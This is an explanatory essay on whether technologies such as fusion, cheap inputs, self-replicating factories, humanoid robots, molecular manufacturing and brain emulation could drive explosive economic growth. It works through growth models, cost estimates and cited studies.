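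If all 10,000 fusion plants existed tomorrow and cost nothing to build or run, and the grid were also free, world output would rise by 3.6% at σ = 0.5, a little more than it now grows in a year. Fusion might be well worth having for other reasons, such as replacing fossil fuels, but a gain of that size would not cause explosive growth.

Slow adoption makes the problem worse. As one contributor to the LessWrong discussion pointed out, computers and the internet raised American productivity only modestly in the 1990s, partly because companies adopted them gradually. If every company had gone from no computers to the computers of 2020 in a single year, growth in that year would have been enormous. Fusion would therefore have to take effect unusually quickly to cause a surge in growth, but power stations are among the slowest things an economy builds.

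### Asteroids, vehicles and better management

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* names asteroid mining and space-based power as possible drivers of growth. Neither would raise output much, because natural resources account for so little of today's income that even free raw materials would raise it by only about 5%. A mining company that brought back a huge amount of platinum would also make the metal's price collapse.

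Self-driving vehicles differ slightly from other cheap inputs because much of the saving is the driver's wage. To that extent, they are a small part of automated labour rather than a cheaper input, and their value depends on how many other jobs machines can take over.

Better management and wider use of existing technology could raise output more than fusion. The person who suggested management on LessWrong cited an experiment in India in which better management raised firms' productivity by 17% within a year. If that worked everywhere, the gain would be larger than the 11% from free energy. In India and China, a firm near the top of the productivity range produces about five times as much as one near the bottom with the same workers and machines.

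Raising the whole world to American productivity would be a far bigger gain. It would multiply world output by about three and a half, enough to sustain 9% growth for some 22 years. Among the candidates on the forum's list that don't involve automating or copying people, only this one could meet the questioner's test for long. But nobody knows how to do it that fast. China's income per person grew by 6.9% a year between 2000 and 2016, and because catching up does nothing for countries that are already ahead, the poorer countries would all have to grow faster than that at the same time. Growth would slow again once they had caught up.

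### Could cheap energy find enough new uses?

The ceiling on these gains depends on σ being below 1, which a proponent of cheap energy could reasonably dispute. Very cheap electricity might make it worthwhile to desalinate seawater, grow vegetables indoors, or make fuel from carbon dioxide captured from the air. To some extent this happens already. The University of Michigan's *U.S. Energy System Factsheet* notes that people may respond to more efficient equipment by using more energy, which is called the rebound effect. If new uses grew so fast that total spending on energy rose as its price fell, σ would be above 1 and the ceiling would disappear.

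Computers are a good test of this idea, because no other input has become so much cheaper or been put to so many new uses. During the boom of the late 1990s, new uses grew faster than the price fell, and Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. It has since dropped to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. People would have to find new uses for energy faster than they did for computers, and keep finding them.

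The same thing happened earlier to farming and manufacturing. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, so growth comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

The record for energy itself suggests the same, though less clearly. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts American spending on energy at 4.8% of GDP in 2020, 5.6% in 2021 and 6.7% in 2022, when prices jumped. If people could easily replace energy with something else, the jump in price should have lowered energy's share. But one year is too short for anyone to replace a furnace or redesign a factory, so σ could be much higher over twenty years. Pielke (2026), in *The Shrinking Economic Weight of Energy*, separates the physical amount of energy used per dollar of GDP from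 spending on energy as a percentage of GDP. New uses could easily raise the amount used per dollar while the spending share kept falling, and the ceiling goes away only if the spending share rises.

Electricity is a better precedent for the optimists than computers are, because it had many uses that people could not have foreseen from what they spent on candles and steam. It let factories put motors wherever they liked, and it gave homes refrigerators, radios and washing machines. Yet American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout, although electricity may have kept it from slowing. Growth may have failed to speed up partly because electrification was slow. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. At that pace, even a technology that doubled output would add only 1.4 percentage points a year to growth.

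A different argument starts from the 1970s, when productivity growth fell at about the same time that American energy use per person stopped rising, after generations of increase. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall treats the two as connected. If he is right, abundant energy might bring back the earlier rate of growth. US energy use has indeed stopped rising, and in 2023 it was 4% below its 2005 peak, by the University of Michigan's figures. Because the population had grown, use per person was down by about 15%.

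Flat energy use accounts for only about a twelfth of the slowdown in American productivity growth after 1973, unless energy contributes much more to output than people pay for it. Growth in output per hour fell by 1.7 percentage points, from 3.3% a year to 1.6%. An input adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of spending, so if energy use per person had kept rising by 2% a year, with a share of 7%, it would have added about 0.14 points. The timing also fits poorly, since productivity growth nearly doubled in the late 1990s while energy use per person hardly rose. And slower growth could itself have caused energy use to flatten, by reducing demand.

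Automating labour could make cheap energy much more valuable. Energy is a small share of spending today because so much spending goes on human work. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, predicts that most obstacles to growth after 2030 will have little to do with human labour and will be more like limits on energy. If machines did most of the work and energy took half of all spending, free energy would double output (at σ = 0.5) instead of raising it by a tenth, so fusion might then matter a great deal.

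### Many improvements at once

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it was slightly wrong to ask which single technology could cause explosive growth without AGI. The question is like asking, before the industrial revolution, which single machine could do all physical work. In Christiano's view, past accelerations came from many improvements that built on one another, not from a few big inventions, and the next one probably will too. Engines took over physical work from people and animals through thousands of machines, each suited to its own job, and computers will take over mental work in the same piecemeal way.

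Christiano also argued that the growth rate has changed more than the American record suggests. The United States grew quickly around 1800 partly because colonists were taking new land, which hides how much technology later raised growth. British income per person grew by 0.4% a year in 1800–1850, 1% in 1850–1900, 0.8% in 1900–1950 and 2.4% in 1950–2000. French growth followed a similar path, from 0.7% to 2.8%. On this view, another doubling or tripling of the growth rate would have precedents.

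The questioner liked this answer best but raised an obvious objection. Computers have been taking over mental work for about seventy years. In the past fifty, nearly every industry has seen many small improvements and some large ones, and machines have replaced people in a great many jobs. Yet growth has not risen, and if anything it has fallen. The questioner asked why the next fifty years of improvements should raise growth when the last fifty did not. The questioner suspected there was a good explanation and mentioned one possibility, that British growth stayed on its old trend for roughly a century after James Watt's steam engine of about 1775.

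The reply seems right but incomplete. Britain and France were also rebuilding after the war and catching up with the United States after 1950, as Christiano partly acknowledged, and the United States, as the leading economy, had no similar jump. Because ideas are getting harder to find, growth would rise only if improvements arrived faster than before or reached much more of the economy.

The gain from free inputs depends heavily on their share of the economy. Software, raw materials and energy have a combined share of 17%, and making them all free would raise output by 20% at σ = 0.5, barely more than the sum of the separate gains. If the free inputs made up half of the economy, output would double. If they made up nine-tenths, it would rise tenfold, enough for about 30% annual growth for a decade. Workers receive around two-thirds of all income, so cheap inputs cannot come close to a nine-tenths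 share while people still do most of the work.

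## Factories and robots that build more of themselves

Machines that could do people's work, including building more machines, would remove the shortage of workers that ends an ordinary investment boom.

### Machines that work without people

Trammell and Korinek describe such an economy with the formula

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Each machine produces A units a year and each worker produces B. The formula adds the two parts instead of multiplying them, because a machine no longer needs anyone to operate it. If one unit of output can become one machine, A is also the number of machines that a machine can build in a year.

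The economy in the earlier example started with 1,000 workers and 1,000 machines, saved a fifth of its output and lost one machine in twenty each year. It stopped growing at 8,000 machines. If the machines can work alone, and A and B are both 1, the same economy produces 2,000 units in the first year, builds 400 machines and loses 50. After ten years it has 8,100 machines and is still growing by about 16% a year, because the 8,000th machine adds as much output as the first.

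In the long run the number of machines grows each year by

s × A − d

where s is the fraction of output saved and d is the fraction of machines that wear out. Here that is 0.2 × 1 − 0.05, or 15%. If A were below 0.25, the machines would wear out faster than they could replace themselves, and growth would stop as before.

A 10% better machine permanently adds two percentage points to growth in this economy, whereas in an ordinary one it raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Growth therefore accelerates here if machines keep improving. The table compares a constant A with one that rises by 2% a year.

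| Year | Output, A constant | Growth | Output, A rising 2% a year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 18% | 2,000 | 19% |
| 10 | 9,100 | 16% | 12,400 | 22% |
| 20 | 37,900 | 15% | 109,000 | 27% |
| 30 | 154,000 | 15% | 1.5 million | 34% |

Growth passes 30% in year 25 if the machines improve, so that A rises. If A stays constant, growth passes 30% only if people save more, and saving half of output instead of a fifth would give growth of 45%. Wages stay the same throughout, but with A constant, workers' share of income falls from half to less than 1% in thirty years.

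### The last human step

Suppose machines take over nine-tenths of all work and people must do the rest. Everyone can move to the remaining tasks, so the same number of people can support ten times as much output. After that, growth again depends on having more workers. If machines do everything, output can keep growing without more workers.

| Work that people must still do | Most that output can grow | Years of 30% growth this allows |
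|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 9 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 11 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 18 |
| None | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

This helps to explain why automating factories has not already caused a surge in growth. Manufacturing is only about a sixth of world output. If every factory worker produced ten times as much, and manufactured goods were poor substitutes for everything else (σ = 0.5), the result would be a one-time increase in world output of about 18%.

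In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks. But this assumes that anyone can do the tasks left to people. If those tasks need rare skills that other people cannot learn quickly, the limited supply of skilled workers stops growth much sooner.

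Robin Hanson thinks that automating factory work is the most likely cause of the next big jump in growth. He argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks or months, and that only the slow growth of the human workforce holds the economy back. If machines could replace almost all factory workers, the economy might double every month or so.

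The machines would have to build the factories as well as run them. If a car plant runs without workers but still takes people two years to build, cars become cheaper. This is a level effect, meaning that it raises output once but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate. If machines also build the plants and the machinery inside them, each plant can help produce the next.

Hanson points out that people can imagine millions of feedback loops, but only about five have ever caused a huge jump in growth, so imagining one is poor evidence that it will cause the next. His target is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself, but the point also applies to automated factories. The case for factories is stronger than most, because in standard growth theory, labour is the input that holds growth back.

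### Closure

Engineers who study self-copying machines use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. The RepRap, a 3D printer from 2008 meant to print copies of itself, could make about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owner had to buy the motors and electronics.

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A rocket would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and workshops would turn these into parts for other robots to assemble, all on solar power. The team thought the seed could copy itself in about a year. They expected it to make 90–96% of what it needed by weight, with Earth supplying the rest, such as computer chips.

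The factory, which NASA never built, would have needed 4 to 10 tonnes of parts from Earth for each copy, to supply the few per cent it couldn't make itself. After ten yearly doublings, the next doubling would have taken 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Measuring closure by weight also makes it look easier than it is, because chips weigh almost nothing but the plants that make them are among the most complicated ever built.

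Closure is much less of a problem on Earth, where a robot factory can buy its chips from a chip factory. The world economy already makes all of its own parts. It cannot manufacture workers, though, so automation would have to supply them.

### How fast could industry copy itself?

The best estimate of A for a real economy comes from Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It combines US government tables showing what industries buy from each other with figures for the equipment each industry uses. Because industries depend on each other's output, as when making steel takes machinery and making machinery takes steel, Binder uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which they can all grow together. The calculation covers 398 industries and assumes that robots and computers replace every worker but production methods otherwise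 stay the same.

The table shows the results if factories run day and night, as in wartime. Each row adds another cost to the ones above it.

| What the estimate includes | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.8 years | 134% |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years | 120% |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 1.0 years | 101% |
| Construction delays | 1.2 years | 80% |
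| Some output consumed | 2.2 years | 38% |

Robots make surprisingly little difference, since making them takes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing version of the economy. Construction takes up about a fifth, and machinery's share rises from 1.1% to 17%. These two industries, along with the mines and power stations that supply them, may be why Binder's doubling times are so much longer than Hanson's, which is a month.

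A real economy would grow slowly at first because it makes too few of the goods needed for fast growth. In the second part of the series, machinery output doubles within months of full automation, but energy output takes about four years to double. The next doubling takes about half as long. The third part looks at redesigning production for a world without workers by leaving out offices, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and bringing back older methods that used more labour and less machinery. These changes shorten the doubling time to four to eight months.

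Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works, has reached similar figures. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide an industrial explosion into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally machines build things atom by atom. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that the first phase could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then copy themselves about once a year, and the machines of the third phase every few days or weeks.

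These estimates agree partly because they come from connected people. Karnofsky started the project that became Binder's series, and Davidson commented on drafts. The estimates also share the assumption that AI can do all the work. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the calculations showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave little idea of how likely it was. That seems fair. The calculations are good evidence that industry could physically grow that fast.

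They also measure physical output rather than GDP, which Binder deliberately avoids estimating because prices would change so much. Physical goods would become very cheap, so each doubling of their quantity would add less to GDP than the last if people still did much of the teaching and nursing. Output of steel and machinery could explode while measured GDP growth stayed well below 30%, too little to count as explosive growth of world output.

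### Robots in 2026

Industrial robot arms have welded and painted cars for decades, but engineers usually had to program every movement in advance. A humanoid robot, with two arms and usually two legs, could in principle do a person's job without anyone redesigning the workplace. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each kind companies made in 2025.

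| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot production has kept growing fast. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The exact number is unknown, and estimates in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1* (2026). The Chinese company Unitree had made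 about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August, by its own count in Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Tesla had not disclosed any output from its new production line by late July, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Larger and more capable ones cost far more, with parts alone costing $30,000 to $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from a price of about $100,000 and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production would then cut the price to about $10,000.

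The robots' limited abilities are a bigger problem than their price. They can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and some are working on trial factory lines. But Denain and Rivière report that most humanoids cannot do much useful work, and that people buy them mainly for research or publicity. The six-month doubling time is therefore weak evidence of how fast sales would grow once buyers expected useful work from the robots.

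The growth rate of robot production also doesn't measure self-replication, because people build these robots in factories that the rest of the economy paid for. Production can double quickly from a small base even if the robots contribute nothing to it.

If robots could do most manual work, demand for them would be enormous. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even a $100,000 robot working at half a person's speed would do so in nine months, leaving aside running costs. Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could grow if a robot this capable arrived at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories. They thought 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million was plausible.

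Factory construction times and a shortage of one part would limit how fast robot production could grow. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarce part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world's entire current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

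Building a robot workforce comparable to the human one would take longer. Todd notes that raising production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if output doubles annually. Using robots to help build factories, or converting car plants, could shorten that.

Advanced factories may not use humanoid robots. *Toward deep automation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, argues that they won't, just as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did not have hands. Binder agrees that robots need not look like people, but uses humanoids in the calculations because they are a simple and probably expensive way to replace a worker.

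### Building with molecules

Smaller machines can work faster because their parts travel shorter distances. An engineer who read Binder's series estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of the normal size. In the 1980s, Drexler had already taken the same idea down to the scale of molecules, proposing molecular machines that could copy themselves.

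Drexler proposed building objects by guiding molecules to exact positions, an approach now usually called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. A tiny arm would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, where it would form a bond. Millions of arms would make small components, and larger machines would join these into bigger ones. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a desktop factory that would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of products an hour.

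If a factory like that could make all of its own parts, A would be nearly 9,000 a year. Starting from one kilogram and doubling every hour, the factories would outweigh the world's annual steel production in less than two days. In practice they would run short of raw materials and energy, or overheat, long before that. With molecular manufacturing, natural resources would therefore limit growth, rather than the speed of copying.

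Living things show that molecular machines can copy themselves. A bacterium can copy itself in twenty minutes, using ribosomes, which assemble proteins one building block at a time. Drexler's critics accept this but doubt that anyone can make the hard, dry, general-purpose machines he has in mind.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 Smalley argued that a chemical reaction depends on many atoms around the one that moves, and that there is no room for enough "fingers" to control them all. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because atoms that bonded to them would not always come off. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, since it moved whole reactive molecules, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot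 make materials such as steel or silicon crystal.

The physicist Richard Jones objected that at this scale, heat makes everything shake violently and surfaces stick together. Biological machines are soft and make use of the shaking, but rigid gears and arms would have to resist it. Drexler's calculations allow for vibration by assuming very stiff materials such as diamond, but nobody can yet build with diamond in this way to test them. In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments.

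Experiments since then have achieved separate parts of the idea:

- In 2003 researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, with mechanical force alone. This weakens Smalley's objection, but it was one atom at a time.
- In 2013 chemists in Manchester made an artificial molecule that joined three amino acids in a set order. It took about 36 hours, whereas a ribosome can add some 20 a second.
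- In 2017 a team at New York University made DNA structures that copied themselves, producing more than seven million copies in 24 cycles. The researchers had to supply the DNA parts ready-made, so closure was very low.

By late 2026 nobody had reported a general-purpose molecular factory, let alone one that could copy itself. The physical objections don't seem to rule one out, but there is no trend in speed or closure from which to estimate when one might be built.

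### When land and metals stay fixed

Even machines that copy themselves need land, metals and energy. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor to an economy in which machines can do all the work. Let x be the fixed factor's share of income. The number of machines grows as fast as output in the long run, so

growth of output = growth of technology + (1 − x) × growth of output

and therefore

growth of output = growth of technology / x.

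Natural resources earn less than 5% of income. If they earned exactly 5% and were the only input in limited supply, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology. Today the multiple is only 1.5, because workers are also in limited supply. American income per person has grown by 2% a year, which at that multiple implies that technology has improved by about 1.3% a year.

| Fixed factor's share | Multiple | Growth if technology improves 1.3% a year |
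|---|---|---|
| 67% (roughly today, with labour fixed) | 1.5 | 2% |
| 20% | 5 | 7% |
| 10% | 10 | 13% |
| 5% | 20 | 27% |

At today's resource share, automation would raise growth to just below the 30% threshold even if technological progress did not speed up. Growth would then be steady, because the fixed supply of resources would cancel the acceleration that improving technology would otherwise cause.

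If technology did not improve, growth would eventually stop, but not soon. In the first example with 1,000 machines, growth ended when output per machine had fallen to a quarter of its starting level. With the number of workers fixed, that took eight times as many machines. With only a 5% fixed factor, it would take about a trillion (4^20) times as many.

That figure is not credible, because it assumes that the fixed factor's share stays at 5%. As with the Duplicator, the share would rise if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and everything else were below 1, and output would then reach a limit. Trammell and Korinek accept that this could happen but do not expect it soon, since the share is not noticeably rising and people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

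A factor of 5,000 is a little over twelve doublings. If the energy needed per unit of output stayed the same, an economy growing 30% a year would use all that sunlight in about 32 years, and one doubling every year would use it in about twelve. So there are enough resources for explosive growth, but for decades at most on this planet, unless the economy can grow without using more energy.

Some materials would run short earlier. Binder finds that quadrupling the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Running everything on solar power and batteries instead would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.5 years. Among metals, copper is the main concern. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, and in an economy ten times as large it might contain 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take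 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron and aluminium ores are plentiful.

One reader replied to Binder that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The reader accepted that people would use less as prices rose, but pointed out that electronics need gold. An estimate based on cost can miss this kind of shortage. Mining is only about 1% of output, so somewhat higher mining costs would barely slow growth, but running out of a metal with no substitute would stop it.

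### Mines, permits and building time

An average new mine takes about 18 years from discovery to first production, and about 30 in the United States, according to the newsletter post *Let's get critical*. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 260,000-fold in 18 years, so it would need new mines to open much faster.

New mines take a long time to open because of deeper deposits, permits and trouble raising money, according to the post. Construction is rarely the main delay. Cheap machine labour could help with exploration, and existing mines could expand, but governments would still decide how long permits take. Binder's faster estimates assume that AI removes regulatory delay entirely, which depends more on politics than on engineering. Binder argues, as Davidson did earlier, that a single country could go ahead alone, but this again leaves open how long the delay might be.

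Building time matters more the faster an economy grows. If every new machine takes t years to install and nothing wears out, the growth rate g satisfies

g = A × e^(−g × t)

because the machines starting work today came from a smaller economy t years ago. With a delay of one year and A equal to 1, the economy doubles about every 15 months. Machines ten times as productive would shorten that to about five months, so a tenfold improvement makes growth only three times as fast. Weekly doubling would therefore need factories that take days to build, whatever the machines inside them could do.

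Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder estimates that with a two-year delay for every building, the doubling time would still be about 17 months if people reinvested everything. That is much slower than Hanson's figure of one month, but it would still mean growth of over 60% a year.

### Would this take general AI?

Specialised machines could spread through mines, factories and building sites in the piecemeal way that Christiano described, while people went on designing products and running companies. The machines would not have to be cheap at first. Trammell and Korinek point out that as long as machines can do all the work at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Suppose a machine costs $1 million for each worker it replaces, or $150,000 a year in interest and wear. A worker paid $60,000 is cheaper today,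 but if wages rise by 2% a year, the machine will be cheaper after about 46 years.

The case against starts with the variety of the remaining work. A self-copying economy has to repair its own machines, deal with late deliveries and build on awkward ground, across hundreds of industries. Writing a separate system for each job may be harder than making one that can learn them all. If somebody did automate every job separately, the systems together would be very like general AI. Hanson also ties the explosion in factory labour to AI as capable as humans, although people sometimes omit that condition when they retell the argument.

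Explosive growth does not require automating the last few per cent of work. If specialised machines did 95% of the work across the whole economy, including in offices, hospitals and schools, and people could move freely into the remaining work, output could grow by 30% a year for eleven years. But specialised machines have been taking over factory work for two centuries without coming close to that share, and a system general enough to do the office work could probably learn to control robots as well.

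## Copied, emulated and enhanced people

The Duplicator causes explosive growth because copies are cheap, start work at once and can do any job a person can, and because people spend the extra output on making more of them. Whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning someone's brain and running it as software, comes closest to the Duplicator. Cloning, embryo selection, higher birth rates and migration are more ordinary ways to add or improve workers.

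| | Cost of one more worker | Delay before work | Range of skills | Does more output bring more workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Perhaps $80 million a year in computing today | None | The original's, with robots for physical work | Yes, if owners buy more computers |
| Cloning | Raising a child | 20 years | Any, after training | Only if people choose to have more children |
| Embryo selection | Raising a child, plus fertility treatment | 20 years | Any, after training | Only if people choose to have more children |
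| Higher birth rates | Raising a child | 20 years | Any, after training | Not in rich countries since about 1880 |
| Migration | Moving and housing | Months | Any | No, since the world has the same number of people |

### Scanning a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation also works the same way inside. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out.

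Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron (nerve cell) from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The finished map of the connections between neurons is called a connectome.

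| Animal | Neurons | Share mapped in this detail |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, since 1986 |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | All, since 2026 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% |

The fly map, published in September 2026, is the largest of a whole brain so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports that more than 150 scientists worked for over seven years on the mouse sample, a cubic millimetre of brain. When the human sample, which is about the same size, was first released, proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

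The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing cheaper methods, gives a similar figure of $7–21 billion for proofreading a mouse brain, adapted from a report by the research charity Wellcome. Wellcome says the proofreading might take 100,000 person-years with today's technology.

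Marblestone and Payne write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that new methods could soon cut the cost of mapping a mouse brain to nearer $30 million. One method makes the tissue swell until its finest details are visible under a light microscope. Another gives neurons different protein labels, so that software can match up the pieces of each neuron with less human help. At the same cost per unit of volume, mapping a human brain would cost about $90 billion. However, Payne runs E11 Bio, and the labelling method was unproven at this scale in 2025.

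Even if a scan cost $90 billion, copies could still be cheap, because one scan could supply any number of them. Spread over a million emulations, the scan would cost $90,000 per copy.

### Modelling and running it

A connectome alone does not show how strongly one neuron affects the next, or how their connection changes with learning. To find out, researchers record neurons in living animals, but nobody has yet recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The most recorded so far is about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish, half of the neurons in the worm, and a million neurons, or 1%, in the mouse. The mouse recording was too slow to catch individual signals.

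Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to fully record a human brain's activity. Modellers would instead have to infer what each part does from its structure, after learning how the two are related in small animals. Some evidence suggests this could work. In one part of the mouse brain, the size of a connection reliably predicts its strength. But forty years after the first map of the 302 neurons in the worm C. elegans, models reproduce only some of its behaviour.

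In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. Its model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and it controlled a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Neuroscientists objected that Eon had joined existing models of the brain and the body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that they also asked how the brain could control the legs when the model seemed to have no spinal cord. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed standards of proof. The objections seem right, because a simulated fly can walk convincingly even if the real fly's wiring isn't what makes it walk.

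In November 2026, Stanford researchers announced a more ambitious project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, trained on data they plan to collect over five years. A model that only learned to match recordings would be a simulation rather than an emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

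Computers can already simulate a network as large as the human brain if the neurons are simple enough. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model with 86 billion neurons that ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, at least 65 times slower than a real brain. Its creators estimated the wiring from ordinary medical scans, so it was not a copy of anyone's mind.

An emulation would be very expensive to run today. Fairly simple models use 15–30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. If human neurons need the same, emulating one brain would fill the memory of at least 4,500 of the largest AI chips sold in 2025. Assuming a rent of $2 an hour per chip, they would cost nearly $80 million a year, or about 1,300 times the pay of a worker on $60,000. If the cost halved every two and a half years, it would take about 26 years to fall to the worker's pay.

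That estimate could be far too low. In a 2008 study, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail matters, which is still unsettled.

### What digital people could do that copies could not

Karnofsky argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that digital people would have a larger effect than the Duplicator. They could run faster than a human brain, perhaps by thousands or millions of times, or more slowly to save money. A digital person could make hundreds of temporary copies to try different ways of learning a skill, then keep and copy the most successful one. The others could retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly and cheaply. Whoever controlled the software could also pause a digital person or reset them to an earlier state.

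An emulated person running at 1,000 times normal speed could do a year's thinking in under nine hours and complete twenty years of education in about a week. But this would take roughly 1,000 times as much computing power, so each dollar would buy no more thinking than at normal speed. Running faster would shorten training and long chains of reasoning, but not construction or slow experiments.

The chance to experiment repeatedly may be worth more. An employer could train 100 copies of the same engineer in different ways, test them all and copy the best. Companies cannot do this with human workers because they cannot copy them.

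Digital people would have no bodies, so they might be poor replacements for nurses or builders. Karnofsky thinks this matters little, because they could still do everything needed to make more computers, and therefore more digital people. His argument assumes that robots would do the mining and manufacturing. Without capable robots, growth would slow once there were enough digital people to do all the office work, because physical work would then limit it.

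Karnofsky also warns that whoever controlled a digital person's surroundings would have almost unlimited power over that person. Laws limiting that power could slow growth, for example by requiring consent for every copy or giving copies a right to rest. Whether digital people would be conscious matters a great deal for those laws but not for growth, which depends only on the work they could do.

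### How fast would such an economy grow?

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world run by emulations, or "ems". Hanson assumes that its economy would double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), calls Hanson's two arguments for this figure astoundingly weak.

One estimate starts from the RepRap printer, which takes about three days to make half of its own parts. If the other half took just as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week, and if they took ten times as long, in five weeks. The other estimate is based on past eras. If the next era sped up growth by as much as farming and industry did, the economy would double every week to every month.

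Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks would hold back growth, from planning laws to shortages of key resources. Ordinary humans, working at their usual slow speed, would also have to do any essential task that ems did badly. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. An Econlib reader replies that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that politics among ems would also run 1,000 times faster.

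If ems and robots could do all the work, the most likely growth rate would be between these two estimates. A printer's copying time leaves out the chip factories and power stations that ems would need, and two past jumps in growth are too few to predict a third. Binder's doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy is a better guide. It implies growth more than ten times as fast as the rate that would amaze Caplan. Caplan's estimate would make more sense if ems could do only part of the work.

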